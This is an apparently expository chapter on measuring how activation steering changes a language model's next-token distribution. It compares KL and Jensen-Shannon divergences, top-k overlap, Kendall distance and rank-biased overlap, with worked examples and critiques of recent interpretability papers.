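Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) came across this problem in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, while studying how far they could move an activation before the output changed. They ran GPT-2 small on ten-token snippets of web text. At layer 1, they moved the last token's activation in 100 equal steps, either towards an activation from another text or towards a random point with similar statistics. Earlier work had found plateaus, where small movements have little effect, followed by a sudden rise in the effect.

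Giglemiani and colleagues found that KL divergence produced the same step-like curve when they moved the activation in a straight line right before the final map to the logits. Because no layers remain at that point to suppress small changes and let larger ones through, they concluded that the step might be an artefact of KL, or possibly of the softmax. They instead used the straight-line distance between final-layer activations as their main measure.

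The six-token example behaves in the same way. With the values of M from the earlier table, where the logit of token i changes by αMᵢ, the results are:

| α | Half the variance | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| 2 | 0.66 | 1.00 | 1.52 |
| 3 | 1.49 | 2.69 | 3.43 |
| 4 | 2.64 | 4.89 | 4.26 |
| 5 | 4.13 | 7.21 | 4.50 |

Every logit changes at a constant rate as α increases, but reverse KL rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. Its slope is α times the variance of M under the steered distribution. The slope is small at low strengths because α is small, and at high strengths because token 6 has nearly all the probability, which leaves little variance. At high strengths, reverse KL approaches −ln 0.01, or 4.61 nats, which is token 6's surprisal under the baseline distribution.

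Forward KL rises slowly at first but doesn't level off here, because its slope equals the amount by which steering has raised the average of M, which starts at zero and settles at 2.36 per unit of α. In a real transformer, forward KL can level off too, once the logits reach the fixed values that Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived for very high steering strengths.

A plot in which KL stays near zero up to some α and then jumps is therefore weak evidence that the model has a threshold. One control is to interpolate linearly between the baseline logits and the logits at the highest α, and compute KL along the way. If this curve has the same jump, the measure alone can produce it. Plotting the square root of KL also helps, since for small changes it is proportional to α. In the example, the square roots of forward KL at strengths 1 to 5 are 0.44, 1.00, 1.64, 2.21 and 2.69, which is close to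 a straight line.

The model may still have real thresholds. Giglemiani and colleagues also found plateaus and sharp rises in the distance between final-layer activations, which is calculated without a logarithm or softmax. The rise was steepest after 41 steps on average when they moved towards another real activation and after 52 when they moved towards a random point. A difference between two kinds of direction under the same measure is better evidence about the model than the shape of a single curve. They studied one layer of one small model, so the pattern may differ in other layers or models.

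When they rescaled the steps so that every path ended at its target, the jumps in their KL curves were more sharply located than those in their distance curves. The output distribution changed abruptly only after they had replaced more than 40% of the original activation. They suggest that the output may be more robust to noise than the final-layer activations are, though the artefact they identified would also sharpen the jumps.

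### Different changes with the same divergence

KL reduces tens of thousands of probability changes to one number, and very different changes can produce the same number. If edit C raised token 6's probability to 0.181 instead of 0.21, its forward KL would equal that of edit A, although A lowers the entropy and C raises it.

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, ran ten instruction-tuned models on 40 prompts that asked for very short answers, and altered the activations once, about an eighth of the way through the network. One intervention halved the activation's component in a subspace of thousands of dimensions, more than 99% of the total. Another left that component unchanged and randomly rotated the activation within the about four dimensions along which activations varied most between prompts.

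The mean forward KL was 0.047 nats for the halving and 0.052 nats for the rotation, with standard errors across models of 0.018 and 0.032. These errors are too large to show whether the two means differ, and a sizeable difference remains possible. At a prompt with a KL of 0.05 nats, Pinsker's inequality allows the probability of a single token to change by up to 0.16.

KL at the output may also be low after a large change inside the model. The rotation turned its target component by more than 100 degrees, but in the seven models without a mixture-of-experts design, later layers largely reversed the change, and by the second-last layer the component was within 2 degrees of its original direction. KL at the output does not distinguish a change that was reversed from one that was small to begin with.

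Other experiments by Guda suggest similar KL values can accompany different effects on generated text. In the same single-pass test, rotating the next ten or so dimensions gave a mean KL of 0.038 nats, close to the 0.052 for the first group. He then rotated each group at every step of generation, about 70% of the way through the network. With the first group, 64% of outputs differed from the baseline at the first token, and 42% became a different kind of response, such as writing advice instead of a story. With the second group, the figures were 28% and 9%. The generation tests used different prompts, a later layer and a sustained intervention, so they don't show what text the single-pass changes would have produced.

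Splitting KL into parts recovers some of the missing information. For any group of tokens with total baseline probability P, forward KL is exactly the sum of

1. the divergence between the group's total share before and after steering, treated as a two-way choice between the group and the rest,
2. P times the divergence within the group, and
3. 1 − P times the divergence within the rest.

Xu applies this to the two most likely tokens. For the three edits, it gives the following.

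| | Pair against the rest | Within the pair | Within the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.111 | 0.002 | 0.047 |
| Edit B | 0 | 0.007 | 0 |
| Edit C | 0.051 | 0 | 0.142 |

Most of A's divergence comes from the leading pair gaining probability from the other tokens, while most of C's comes from changes among those other tokens. Xu altered final activations along the directions to which the logits are least sensitive, and compared the results with those of random changes of the same length. The first two parts accounted for 85 to 99% of the additional KL, so the effect was mainly on the leading candidates. The group can also be the tokens that steering is meant to affect, and the third part then measures the disturbance among all the others.

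### Computing KL accurately

KL should be computed from log-probabilities, without first computing the probabilities and then taking their logarithms. If m is the largest logit,

ln pᵢ = zᵢ − m − ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ − m)

This function, log-softmax, is standard in machine-learning libraries. Subtracting m prevents overflow, which in 16-bit floating point would occur for any logit above about 11. Computing log-probabilities directly prevents underflow, in which a very small probability rounds to zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity.

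Rounding in the logits also affects KL. The bfloat16 format, which many models use to save memory, can represent numbers between 16 and 32 only in steps of 0.125. If both runs round their logits this way and the errors are independent, rounding alone can produce a KL of about 0.001 nats when many tokens share the probability. The average KL in Duan's experiments is no larger than that. Converting the logits to 32-bit numbers afterwards does not restore the lost digits.

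Xu ran all the models in 32-bit precision, even those whose weights were stored in bfloat16. Guda used mostly 16-bit formats, and notes that the choice of precision can change which token is most likely when two candidates are nearly tied. His KL values of about 0.05 are well above the rounding error estimated here, but a study of much weaker interventions would need higher numerical precision.

Small KL values are also hard to compute accurately because positive and negative terms nearly cancel, as in edit B. Rounding can then make the total slightly negative, which is impossible for a true KL. Adding qᵢ − pᵢ to each term of the forward sum avoids this by making every term zero or positive. The added amounts sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, so the KL doesn't change.

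Some code replaces probabilities below a floor, such as one in a million, with the floor itself. This avoids infinite values but can change the result substantially. If steering raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to 0.20, reverse KL is 5.03 nats, but with a floor of one in a million on the baseline, it is 2.26 nats. The floor also distorts the tail as a whole, since across a vocabulary of 256,000 tokens it could add as much as 0.256 to the total probability. Log-softmax makes a floor unnecessary in most cases, and a study that still uses one should report its value.

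KL has no upper limit, so even finite values can be very large. Forward KL is infinite if any token has nonzero baseline probability but zero steered probability, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) notes for model training. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) gives the corresponding condition for reverse KL, which is infinite if any token has zero baseline probability but nonzero steered probability. In exact arithmetic, a softmax with finite logits never produces a zero, so an infinite result points to underflow or to code that has set some logits to minus infinity.

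Averages over many positions are therefore sensitive to a few extreme ones. If KL is 0.01 at 99 positions and 10 at one position, the mean is about 0.11, which is far from the value at any position. Xu's results have a milder version of this problem. In every model, changes along the least sensitive directions had several times the mean KL of random changes, but their effect was larger than random in only 47 to 68% of documents. Reporting the median and a high percentile alongside the mean shows whether steering changed most predictions a little or a few of them a lot.

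## Jensen-Shannon divergence and its upper bound

KL divergence depends on the order of p and q, and it has no upper limit. Jensen-Shannon divergence (JS) avoids both problems by comparing each distribution with their average. The average, m, gives token i the probability mᵢ = (pᵢ + qᵢ)/2, and JS is the mean of two KL divergences:

JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p||m) + ½ KL(q||m)

Expanding the logarithms gives the same quantity in terms of entropy:

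JS(p, q) = H(m) − ½ H(p) − ½ H(q)

JS is therefore the entropy of the average distribution minus the average of the two entropies. Edit B leaves the entropy unchanged at 1.32896 nats, but the average of the two distributions has an entropy of 1.33063 nats, so JS is about 0.0017 nats.

JS is symmetric because swapping p and q doesn't change m. It is also at most ln 2, which is 0.693 nats or 1 bit. Since mᵢ is at least half of pᵢ, the ratio pᵢ/mᵢ never exceeds 2, and its logarithm never exceeds ln 2. The same is true of qᵢ/mᵢ. Both KL terms are averages of these logarithms, so JS can't exceed ln 2 either. It reaches this limit only if no token has nonzero probability under both p and q. Lin (1991), in *Divergence measures based on the Shannon entropy*, emphasised that measures of this kind, unlike KL, stay defined when a token has zero probability under one distribution but not the other.

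Suppose a fair coin decides whether the next token comes from the baseline or the steered model. JS is the average information that the token provides about the result of the toss. At the upper bound of 1 bit, the token is always enough to identify the model that produced it.

Lin also derived bounds relating these measures to the chance of misclassification and to the variational distance. That distance is twice T, the share of probability that steering moves from some tokens to others. With JS in nats, two bounds of this kind are

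JS / ln 2 ≤ T ≤ √(2 JS)

For edit C, the bounds are 0.09 and 0.35, and the actual share is 0.20.

### The square root as a distance

JS is not strictly a distance because it violates the triangle inequality, under which a direct route is never longer than a detour. Doubling a small steering strength roughly quadruples JS, so the JS between zero and the doubled strength is about twice the sum of the JS values for the two halves.

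The square root of JS does satisfy the triangle inequality and is a metric. *A new metric for probability distributions* (Endres and Schindelin, 2003) introduced a version of it that differs only by a constant factor. *A New Class of Metric Divergences on Probability Spaces* (Osterreicher and Vajda, 2003) included the sum of the same two KL terms in a wider class. The triangle inequality helps when comparing several steering vectors with one baseline. If two vectors each produce a JS of 0.01 from the baseline, the square roots are 0.1, so the square root of the JS between the two steered distributions is at most 0.2 and the JS itself is at most 0.04.

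Some software, including SciPy, returns the square root of the divergence under the name Jensen-Shannon. For edit C, SciPy's function would give 0.25 instead of 0.062. A reported value needs its unit and a note on whether it is the square root.

### Small changes and the three edits

For small changes, JS is about a quarter of KL in either direction. The average m lies halfway between p and q, so it differs from each by half as much as they differ from one another. KL grows with the square of a small difference, so both KL terms in the definition are about a quarter of KL(p||q), and so is their mean. Written out,

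KL ≈ ½ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ and JS ≈ ⅛ Σᵢ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

The sum is a chi-squared distance, and Endres and Schindelin note that its square root approximates their metric. At low steering strengths, the JS and KL curves therefore have nearly the same shape, so plotting both adds little.

For larger changes, JS grows more slowly than the KL divergences. Taneja, Pardo and Menendez give an upper bound on JS of a quarter of the sum of the two KL directions. Comparing the formulas token by token halves this bound to an eighth of the sum, or a quarter of the mean. With t = pᵢ/qᵢ, the functions that the two measures apply to each token have second derivatives of 1/(2t(1+t)) for JS and (1+t)/t² for the sum of the KLs. Their ratio, t/(2(1+t)²), is at most 1/8, with equality only at t = 1.

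| | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) | JS (nats) | JS (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | 0.159 | 0.097 | 0.028 | 0.041 |
| Edit B | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.0017 | 0.0024 |
| Edit C | 0.193 | 0.461 | 0.062 | 0.089 |

JS is 25% of the mean KL for edit B, 22% for A and 19% for C. All three measures rank C first, A second and B last, but C's value is 1.2 times A's under forward KL, 4.8 times under reverse KL and 2.2 times under JS.

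The rankings can differ when a probability changes by several orders of magnitude. In the next table, steering changes the probability of one token and rescales the others in proportion.

| Change to one token | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 0.40 to one in a million | 4.85 | 0.51 | 0.164 |
| From 0.40 to one in a billion | 7.62 | 0.51 | 0.164 |
| From one in a million to 0.20 | 0.22 | 2.26 | 0.075 |
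| From one in a billion to 0.20 | 0.22 | 3.64 | 0.075 |

JS is larger for the suppressed token than for the promoted one, as is forward KL, while reverse KL is larger for the promoted token. For both tokens, JS hardly depends on how small the lower of the token's two probabilities is. Each direction of KL is nearly insensitive to one kind of change in the tail, while JS is nearly insensitive to both kinds.

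### Saturation

*Inequalities between the Jensen-Shannon and Jeffreys divergences* describes the same effect for two outcomes. If one distribution stays fixed and the other's probability for one outcome approaches zero, JS approaches a value below ln 2, while the sum of the KL divergences in both directions grows without limit.

The earlier example with invented values of M shows how this affects a plot against steering strength.

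| α | Probability of token 6 | Forward KL | Reverse KL | JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.087 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.049 |
| 2 | 0.414 | 1.00 | 1.52 | 0.230 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 2.69 | 3.43 | 0.476 |
| 4 | 0.947 | 4.89 | 4.26 | 0.606 |
| 5 | 0.984 | 7.21 | 4.50 | 0.646 |

Between strengths 4 and 5, forward KL rises by 47% and JS by 7%. JS can't exceed 0.665 here at any steering strength, because the baseline gives token 6 a probability of 0.01, so the two distributions always overlap by at least that much.

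Whether this saturation is a fault depends on the question. Text sampled at strengths 4 and 5 would be much the same, since token 6 has about 95% of the probability at strength 4 and 98% at strength 5. JS reflects that similarity better than forward KL does. But it is a poor measure of how thoroughly steering has suppressed the original candidates, and so of how hard it would be to restore them with a second intervention. Saturation also weakens any comparison that relies on equal JS, such as the one in *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (Ferrara, 2026), which rescales random control vectors to match a steering vector's mean JS.

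The JS curve has the same step shape as the reverse KL curve, so a step in a JS plot is equally weak evidence of a threshold in the model.

### Which tokens contribute

Each token's contribution to JS is zero or positive, whereas terms in a KL sum can be negative, so the JS total can be meaningfully divided into per-token shares. Token 6 accounts for 91% of edit C's JS. For edit A, the four tokens that lose probability account for 85%, and no single token accounts for more than a third.

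Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, found that a few tokens accounted for most of the JS in real models. They studied how hints about a user's race, gender or age change film recommendations in five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 50 scenarios, they wrote matched conversations with and without the hints, ended both with the same request for five films, and computed JS between the two distributions for the first token of the reply. In the high-divergence samples they inspected, the top 20 tokens accounted for over 90% of JS, out of vocabularies of 33,000 to 152,000. These tokens were mostly the beginnings of titles associated with the hinted identity, rather than common function words. JS may be less concentrated in samples with low divergence. The tokens that contribute most to JS also need not be the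 most probable, so a list of only the most probable tokens could miss some of them.

Yan and colleagues chose JS over KL because JS is symmetric, bounded, and stable when the distributions barely overlap. KL can become arbitrarily large in that case, for example when the first token of a film title is likely after one conversation and nearly impossible after the other.

They used JS to find the layers that carry the hint's effect. For each layer, they copied the last token's activation from the hinted run into the neutral run and calculated

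effect = 1 − JS(patched, hinted) / (JS(neutral, hinted) + 0.005)

Yan and colleagues limited the score to between 0 and 1 and averaged it over samples. The score is not proportional to how far the patch moves the output. For small changes, a patch that moves the distribution halfway leaves a quarter of the original JS and scores about 0.75. Taking the square roots of the JS values first would give about 0.5. The 0.005 added to the denominator prevents division by nearly zero, but if the original JS is also 0.005, a patch with no effect scores 0.5. Yan and colleagues reduced this problem by dropping the 40% of samples with the lowest original JS.

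Their ranking of layers depended little on the measure. When they replaced JS with symmetric KL or total variation distance (T above), 7 to 9 of the top 10 layers stayed in the top 10.

### JS and KL with the same threshold

The choice between JS and KL made a large difference in *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), which compares the layers of one unmodified model rather than studying steering. Chen and colleagues applied the model's final logit map to each layer's activation to get a provisional next-token distribution, then compared it with the final one. They counted a token as "deep-thinking" if its JS first fell to 0.5 or below in roughly the last 15% of layers, and tested whether responses with a larger share of such tokens were more accurate.

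For GPT-OSS-120B at its medium reasoning setting, the correlations with accuracy on two sets of competition mathematics problems were as follows.

| | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| JS | 0.869 | 0.895 |
| KL | −0.698 | 0.409 |

Each correlation comes from only five groups of responses, but noise is unlikely to explain gaps this large. The study's main results for the same model and problems, also using JS divergence, were 0.862 and 0.941.

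Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to KL's asymmetry and numerical instability, but they also used a threshold of 0.5 for both measures. A JS of 0.5 is at least half the maximum, while a KL of 0.5 corresponds to a JS of only about 0.12 if the quarter rule roughly holds. Switching to KL therefore required a layer's prediction to be much closer to the final one before the token counted as settled. A fairer test would use a separate threshold for each measure. Yan and colleagues only ranked layers, and a change of scale can leave a ranking intact even when it changes which values fall below a fixed threshold.

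JS values are also hard to compare when they are computed over different sets of outcomes. Chen and colleagues converted every layer to the same vocabulary. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) instead uses JS to compare distributions of feature activations. Each layer has its own features, so the paper warns against comparing absolute values between layers.

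### A small average JS and a loss of fluency

Ahmed (2026), in *Limits of n-gram Style Control for LLMs via Logit-Space Injection*, measured JS while trying to give TinyLlama-1.1B the style of a chosen text. The method changes the logits rather than the activations. It adds λ times a weighted sum of log-probabilities to each token's logit, with the log-probabilities based on counts of single words, pairs and triples in the style text. The style texts were *Don Quixote*, news headlines and abstracts of scientific papers. Ahmed generated 256 tokens from each of 20 prompts at 14 values of λ from 0 to 1, always using the most likely token.

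Average JS rose roughly monotonically with λ and reached 0.064 bits for *Don Quixote*, 0.053 for headlines and 0.056 for abstracts. These values are only about 5 to 6% of the 1-bit maximum, but the generated text became far less fluent. For *Don Quixote*, the text's perplexity under the unmodified model improved from 43.4 to 21.1 at λ = 0.1, then exceeded 1,500 at 0.8 and 2,400 at 0.9. Perplexity reached 25,000 to 27,000 for headlines at high strengths and was already above 6,000 for abstracts at λ = 0.15.

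The perplexity averages probably depend heavily on a few texts, and they exaggerated some failures. One story that Ahmed prints in full had a perplexity of only 2.9 at λ = 1. Perplexity also missed some failures. A story at λ = 0.6 that kept repeating the line "You're welcome" scored 1.7, slightly better than the unsteered story's 1.9.

The average JS can stay low while the text becomes incoherent, for several reasons. First, 0.06 bits is a larger change than it seems next to the maximum of 1 bit. It lies between edits A and C, and the bounds given earlier allow steering to move up to about 29% of the probability at an average step. With greedy decoding, a much smaller change can alter the text. Edit B changes the model's choice of word with a JS of 0.0024 bits, about 1/25 of that average.

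Averaging also hides rare but important changes. If steering replaces the entire distribution at one position in a 256-token text, the mean JS rises by at most 0.004 bits, even though the change at that position might determine whether the model answers a question or refuses. A mean KL would be more likely to show the change, because a single extreme position can dominate it. A report that uses mean JS therefore also needs to list the highest values and their positions.

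JS also depends on the text used to compute it. Ahmed computed it at each step of generation, so both distributions were conditioned on text the steered model had already generated. Once that text starts to loop, the unmodified model also assigns high probability to the loop continuing, and JS can fall even as the output becomes useless. Computing JS on a fixed, ordinary text would avoid this problem, but it would not detect the loops either.

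JS, like KL, does not show whether steering moves the output towards its target. In Ahmed's formula, the added log-probabilities are never positive, and tokens missing from the tables for the current context keep their original logits. Taken as written, the formula therefore lowers the logits of words that occur in the style text relative to words that don't. The headline results are consistent with this: the share of generated tokens found among the corpus's 5,000 most common fell from 0.826 to 0.454 at λ = 0.9. JS would rise with λ whether the formula pushed towards the style or away from it. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching* (Dura, Öztürk and Tekir, 2026) pairs JS with the gap between the correct answer's logit and the highest competing logit, which shows whether a change favours the correct answer.

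## Top-k overlap and changes in rank

Entropy, KL and JS all depend on the sizes of the probabilities, and none of them shows directly whether steering changed which tokens are most likely. The top token can change even when the divergence is very small, as in edit B. Rank measures compare the order of the tokens and ignore how probable each one is.

Top-k overlap takes the k most likely tokens from each distribution and gives the share that the two lists have in common. If they share n tokens,

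overlap = n / k

Some papers report the Jaccard index instead, which divides n by the number of different tokens in the two lists together:

Jaccard = n / (2k − n)

For edit C at k = 3, the baseline list is tokens 1, 2 and 3, and the steered list is tokens 1, 2 and 6. They share two tokens out of three, so the overlap is 2/3. Together they contain four different tokens, so the Jaccard index is 1/2.

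| | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A, overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit B, overlap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Edit C, overlap | 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Edit C, Jaccard | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.67 |

For one pair of lists, the overlap and the Jaccard index can each be calculated from the other, since the Jaccard index equals overlap / (2 − overlap). This doesn't work for averages. If the top-3 overlap is 1 at one position and 1/3 at another, the mean overlap is 0.67 and the mean Jaccard index is 0.60, but converting the mean overlap to a Jaccard index would give 0.50. A paper therefore has to state which measure it averaged.

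Edit A keeps an overlap of 1 at every k because it leaves the order of the tokens unchanged. Overlap also misses large changes in probability within the top k. If steering raised token 3 from 0.15 to 0.90 and reduced the others in proportion, the top three would still be tokens 1, 2 and 3. The top-3 overlap would be 1, although the forward KL would be 1.55 nats and the model would nearly always choose token 3.

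### Flips of the most likely token

The top-1 flip rate is the share of positions at which the two distributions have different most likely tokens. It equals 1 minus the average top-1 overlap. Under greedy decoding, a flip means that the steered model would output a different token from the baseline model after the same text. Edit B causes a flip, although its top-3 overlap stays at 1.

Whether steering changes the top token depends on the baseline's lead as well as on the steering. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (Chen, Cheng et al., 2026) gives a condition under which the top token stays the same: every logit must change by less than half the gap between the top two. In the six-token baseline that gap is 0.134, so the top token can't change if every logit changes by less than 0.067. Edit B exceeds this limit, changing both of the top two logits by 0.134. Larger changes don't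 always change the top token. Edit A raises the logit of token 1 by 1.59 but raises token 2 by less, so token 1 stays on top.

Two steering vectors of similar strength can have different flip rates just because one was tested on prompts with more near-ties between the top two tokens. Recording the gap between those tokens at each position before steering makes this visible. The flip rate also gives equal weight to a change from "large" to "big" and a change from "yes" to "no", so the flipped tokens are worth reading.

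Even a low flip rate on fixed text can lead to very different generated text, because the two versions of the model continue from different text after the first flip. If each position has a 1% chance of flipping, independently of the others, greedy decoding would produce the same 100 tokens only about 37% of the time. A flip between near-tied tokens matters much less if the model samples. Edit B, for example, changes the chance of drawing token 1 by only five percentage points.

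### Measures of order

The order within a longer list needs a separate measure. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar (2003) studied this problem for search engines in *Comparing Top k Lists*. They point out that a measure based only on shared items would score two top-10 lists as very close even if one is the reverse of the other.

One of their solutions extends Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of items that two rankings put in opposite orders. Top-k lists complicate the count because an item may appear in only one of them. Fagin and colleagues take every pair of items from the combined lists and assign a penalty:

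- If both items appear in both lists, the penalty is 0 for the same order and 1 for opposite orders.
- If one list has both items and the other has only one of them, the item in both lists must rank higher in the second list. The penalty is 0 if it also ranks higher in the first, and 1 if it doesn't.
- If each list has a different one of the two items, the lists disagree and the penalty is 1.
- If one list has both items and the other has neither, the second list gives no information about their order. The penalty is then a fixed number between 0 and 1. Fagin and colleagues describe 0 as optimistic and 1/2 as neutral.

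The Kendall distance is the sum of these penalties. At k = 3 it is 1 for edit B, which reverses tokens 1 and 2, and also 1 for edit C, where tokens 3 and 6 each appear in only one list. Two top-10 lists with the same tokens in reverse order have a distance of 45, and two with no tokens in common have a distance of 145 under the neutral penalty. A researcher with the full logits can look up every token's rank in both distributions, so the missing information in the last case is a problem only when nothing beyond the top-k lists is available.

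Kendall distance gives a swap at ranks 1 and 2 the same weight as a swap at ranks 49 and 50. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010), in *A similarity measure for indefinite rankings*, wanted a measure that gives high ranks more weight, handles lists with only some items in common, and changes in one direction as the comparison goes deeper. Their rank-biased overlap (RBO) is a weighted average of the top-d overlap, written O_d, over all depths d:

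RBO = (1 − s) Σ_d s^(d−1) O_d

The parameter s is between 0 and 1, and the average depth under these weights is 1/(1 − s), which is 2 ranks at s = 0.5 and 10 ranks at s = 0.9. Scores range from 0 for rankings with nothing in common to 1 for identical rankings.

| | Top-1 flip | Top-3 overlap | Kendall distance, k = 3 | RBO, s = 0.5 | RBO, s = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit A | no | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
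| Edit B | yes | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Edit C | no | 0.67 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

By RBO, edit B is a larger change than edit C, but by KL and JS it is far smaller. The size of the RBO difference depends on s, so an RBO value is hard to interpret without knowing s. Neither RBO nor Kendall distance depends on the sizes of the probabilities, so both would give the same result for edit B if tokens 1 and 2 had started at 0.59 and 0.16.

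### A large change in rank with almost no divergence

Rank measures and divergences can disagree widely. Okamoto and Sarti (2026) report an extreme case in *Encoded Early, Used Late*. They used activation patching to find the layers at which Llama-3.3-70B begins to use its estimate of a conversation partner's expertise. For each of 48 pairs of conversations that differed in one participant's expertise, they added the difference between the two conversations' activations at one layer.

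They compared the patched and unpatched predictions just before the model wrote its next message. The average top-5 overlap was 0.97 for patches at the first layers and fell to about 0.67 by layer 32 of 80, so patches at that depth replaced about a third of the top five tokens on average. They also computed KL and JS divergence, but left them out because the values were tiny, on the order of 10⁻⁸.

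Pinsker's inequality shows how unusual this combination is. If the KL divergence in either direction is D nats, the total share of probability that moves between tokens, T, is at most √(D/2).

Suppose token u drops out of the top five and token v replaces it. Then u was at least as likely as v before the patch, and v is at least as likely as u after it. The drop in u and the rise in v must together cover the original gap between them. Neither change can exceed T, so

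p_u − p_v ≤ 2T ≤ √(2D)

For D = 10⁻⁸, the gap is at most 0.00014. If 10⁻⁸ was an average over the 48 pairs, no pair could have a KL above 4.8 × 10⁻⁷, and the gap would still be at most 0.001. The exchanged tokens must already have had almost equal probabilities.

This could happen if one token had nearly all the probability and the other four in the top five had almost none, but the top token's probability would have to be extremely close to 1. If that probability stays at 1 − ε, the KL is ε times the KL between the renormalized distributions over the remaining tokens. If the patch changed that renormalized distribution by 0.1 nats, which is less than edit A's forward KL, the top token's probability would have to be about 0.9999999.

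That seems unlikely for the first word of a chat message about planning a study, where several openings are usually plausible. The patches were also large. In the same runs, late patches rotated the final-layer activation by roughly 53 degrees (a cosine dissimilarity of about 0.40). If the model ran in bfloat16, rounding alone could produce a KL far above 10⁻⁸.

Okamoto and Sarti don't explain the tiny values or give the formula behind them. Two common coding errors would produce values of this size while leaving the ranking, and so the overlap, correct:

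- The code may average the KL terms over the vocabulary instead of adding them up, which is the default setting of PyTorch's KL function. Llama 3.3 has about 128,000 tokens, so a reported 10⁻⁸ would mean a true KL of about 0.0013 nats.
- The code may apply the softmax to probabilities instead of logits. This makes both distributions almost uniform. If one token lost 0.05 of probability to another, the KL computed this way would be only about 2 × 10⁻⁸.

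A numerical error is therefore a more likely explanation than an almost certain next token, and the code that Okamoto and Sarti released should make it possible to check. These values don't affect their main result, which relies on a trained classifier, but they do affect how to interpret the top-5 overlap. A fall to 0.67 could mean a real change in what the model would write or a reshuffling of tokens it would almost never choose.

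### Choosing k

The value of k should depend on how the model will generate text. For greedy decoding, k = 1 is the natural choice. If a system samples only from the 50 most likely tokens, the top-50 overlap shows how much steering changes the set of tokens the model can produce. When the decoding method doesn't determine k, any fixed value will be too large at some positions and too small at others. After "The Eiffel Tower is in", four of the top five tokens may have negligible probability, while at the start of a story the top five may cover only a small part of the total probability.

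Changes in rank also depend on the spacing of the logits. In *The Geometry of Language Model Logits*, Narashiman, Venkatramanan and Seshadri (2026) sorted the logits of ten models from four families on the text of ten books. Over the top 2,000 ranks, the logit at rank r was close to a constant minus α ln r, where the slope α (unrelated to steering strength) was between about 1.4 and 1.7. At a slope of 1.5, the gap is 0.27 between ranks 5 and 6 but only 0.03 between ranks 50 and 51.

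Tokens near the cut-off therefore swap much more easily at large k, but each swap changes a smaller share of the list. With this spacing, the two effects roughly cancel, so random logit changes with a standard deviation of 0.3 would replace about 8% of the list whether k is 20 or 500. A larger k does not reduce the effect of noise, and it adds tokens the model rarely generates.

The size of the list can also vary. Each distribution's list is then the smallest set of most likely tokens that holds a given share of the probability, such as 85%, as in top-p sampling. The two sets may differ in size, so the Jaccard index is the better way to compare them.

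| | Smallest set holding 85% | Jaccard with baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1, 2, 3 | – |
| Edit A | 1, 2 | 0.67 |
| Edit B | 1, 2, 3 | 1 |
| Edit C | 1, 2, 3, 6 | 0.75 |

Unlike the fixed-k overlap, this version detects edit A, because sharpening shrinks the set. Swaps among tokens with negligible probability also don't affect it. If one token had nearly all the probability in Okamoto and Sarti's runs, both sets would contain only that token and the index would be 1. However, a tiny change can move a token near the threshold into or out of the set, and after some texts the set may contain thousands of tokens.

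With either method, it helps to report the exchanged tokens' probabilities. In edit C at k = 3, the token that left the list had a baseline probability of 0.15, and the one that entered had a steered probability of 0.21. Overlap alone would not distinguish this exchange from one between two tokens with probabilities of one in a million.

### Divergences from truncated lists

Researchers also use top-k lists in place of the full distributions, because many commercial interfaces return only the most likely tokens and storing 128,000 probabilities for every position takes a lot of space. When they compute KL or JS from these lists, the result depends on how they treat tokens that appear in only one list.

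In *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) combined the top K tokens of both models into one set, looked up the probability that each model gives to every token in the set, and rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over that set. This requires access to both full distributions at the time of measurement, but no token in the set is missing a probability from either model.

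They applied the method to model editing, which changes a model's weights to alter a stored fact. After making 2,000 sequential edits to Llama-3-8B, they measured the change on prompts about other facts. Some of these prompts used the edit's wording with a different subject, and others asked for the facts in different words. The table also includes their version of Kendall's tau, which is 1 if the two models order the merged tokens identically and −1 if their orders are opposite.

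| K | JS, same wording | JS, different wording | Tau, same wording | Tau, different wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.290 | 0.242 | −0.016 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.293 | 0.245 | −0.022 | 0.028 |
| 100 | 0.294 | 0.246 | 0.001 | 0.039 |

The edits changed the most likely answer on about half of the unrelated prompts. The top-1 flip rate, which doesn't depend on K, was 0.566 for prompts with the same wording and 0.493 for the others. JS was also higher for prompts with the same wording, and it hardly changes with K.

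The tau values are harder to interpret. A tau of zero normally means that two rankings are unrelated, but not when the lists are merged. If one token is only in the first model's list and another is only in the second's, the models always disagree about their order. Two unrelated rankings of a large vocabulary would have almost no listed tokens in common, and tau would be about −0.5, so the values near zero reflect some remaining agreement. Rizwan and colleagues suggest that tau separates the two kinds of prompt best at small K, because a larger K adds many pairs of less likely tokens. The data support this only weakly, as the difference in tau between them is 0.046 at K = 20, 0.050 at K = 50 and 0.038 at K = 100.

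The choice of K mattered more in the test of whether answers from the edits had entered the top K on unrelated prompts. At K = 20, this happened on 2.3% of prompts with the same wording and 2.1% of the others, so a study that used only K = 20 would have found almost no difference between the two groups. At K = 100, the figures were 14.2% and 7.2%.

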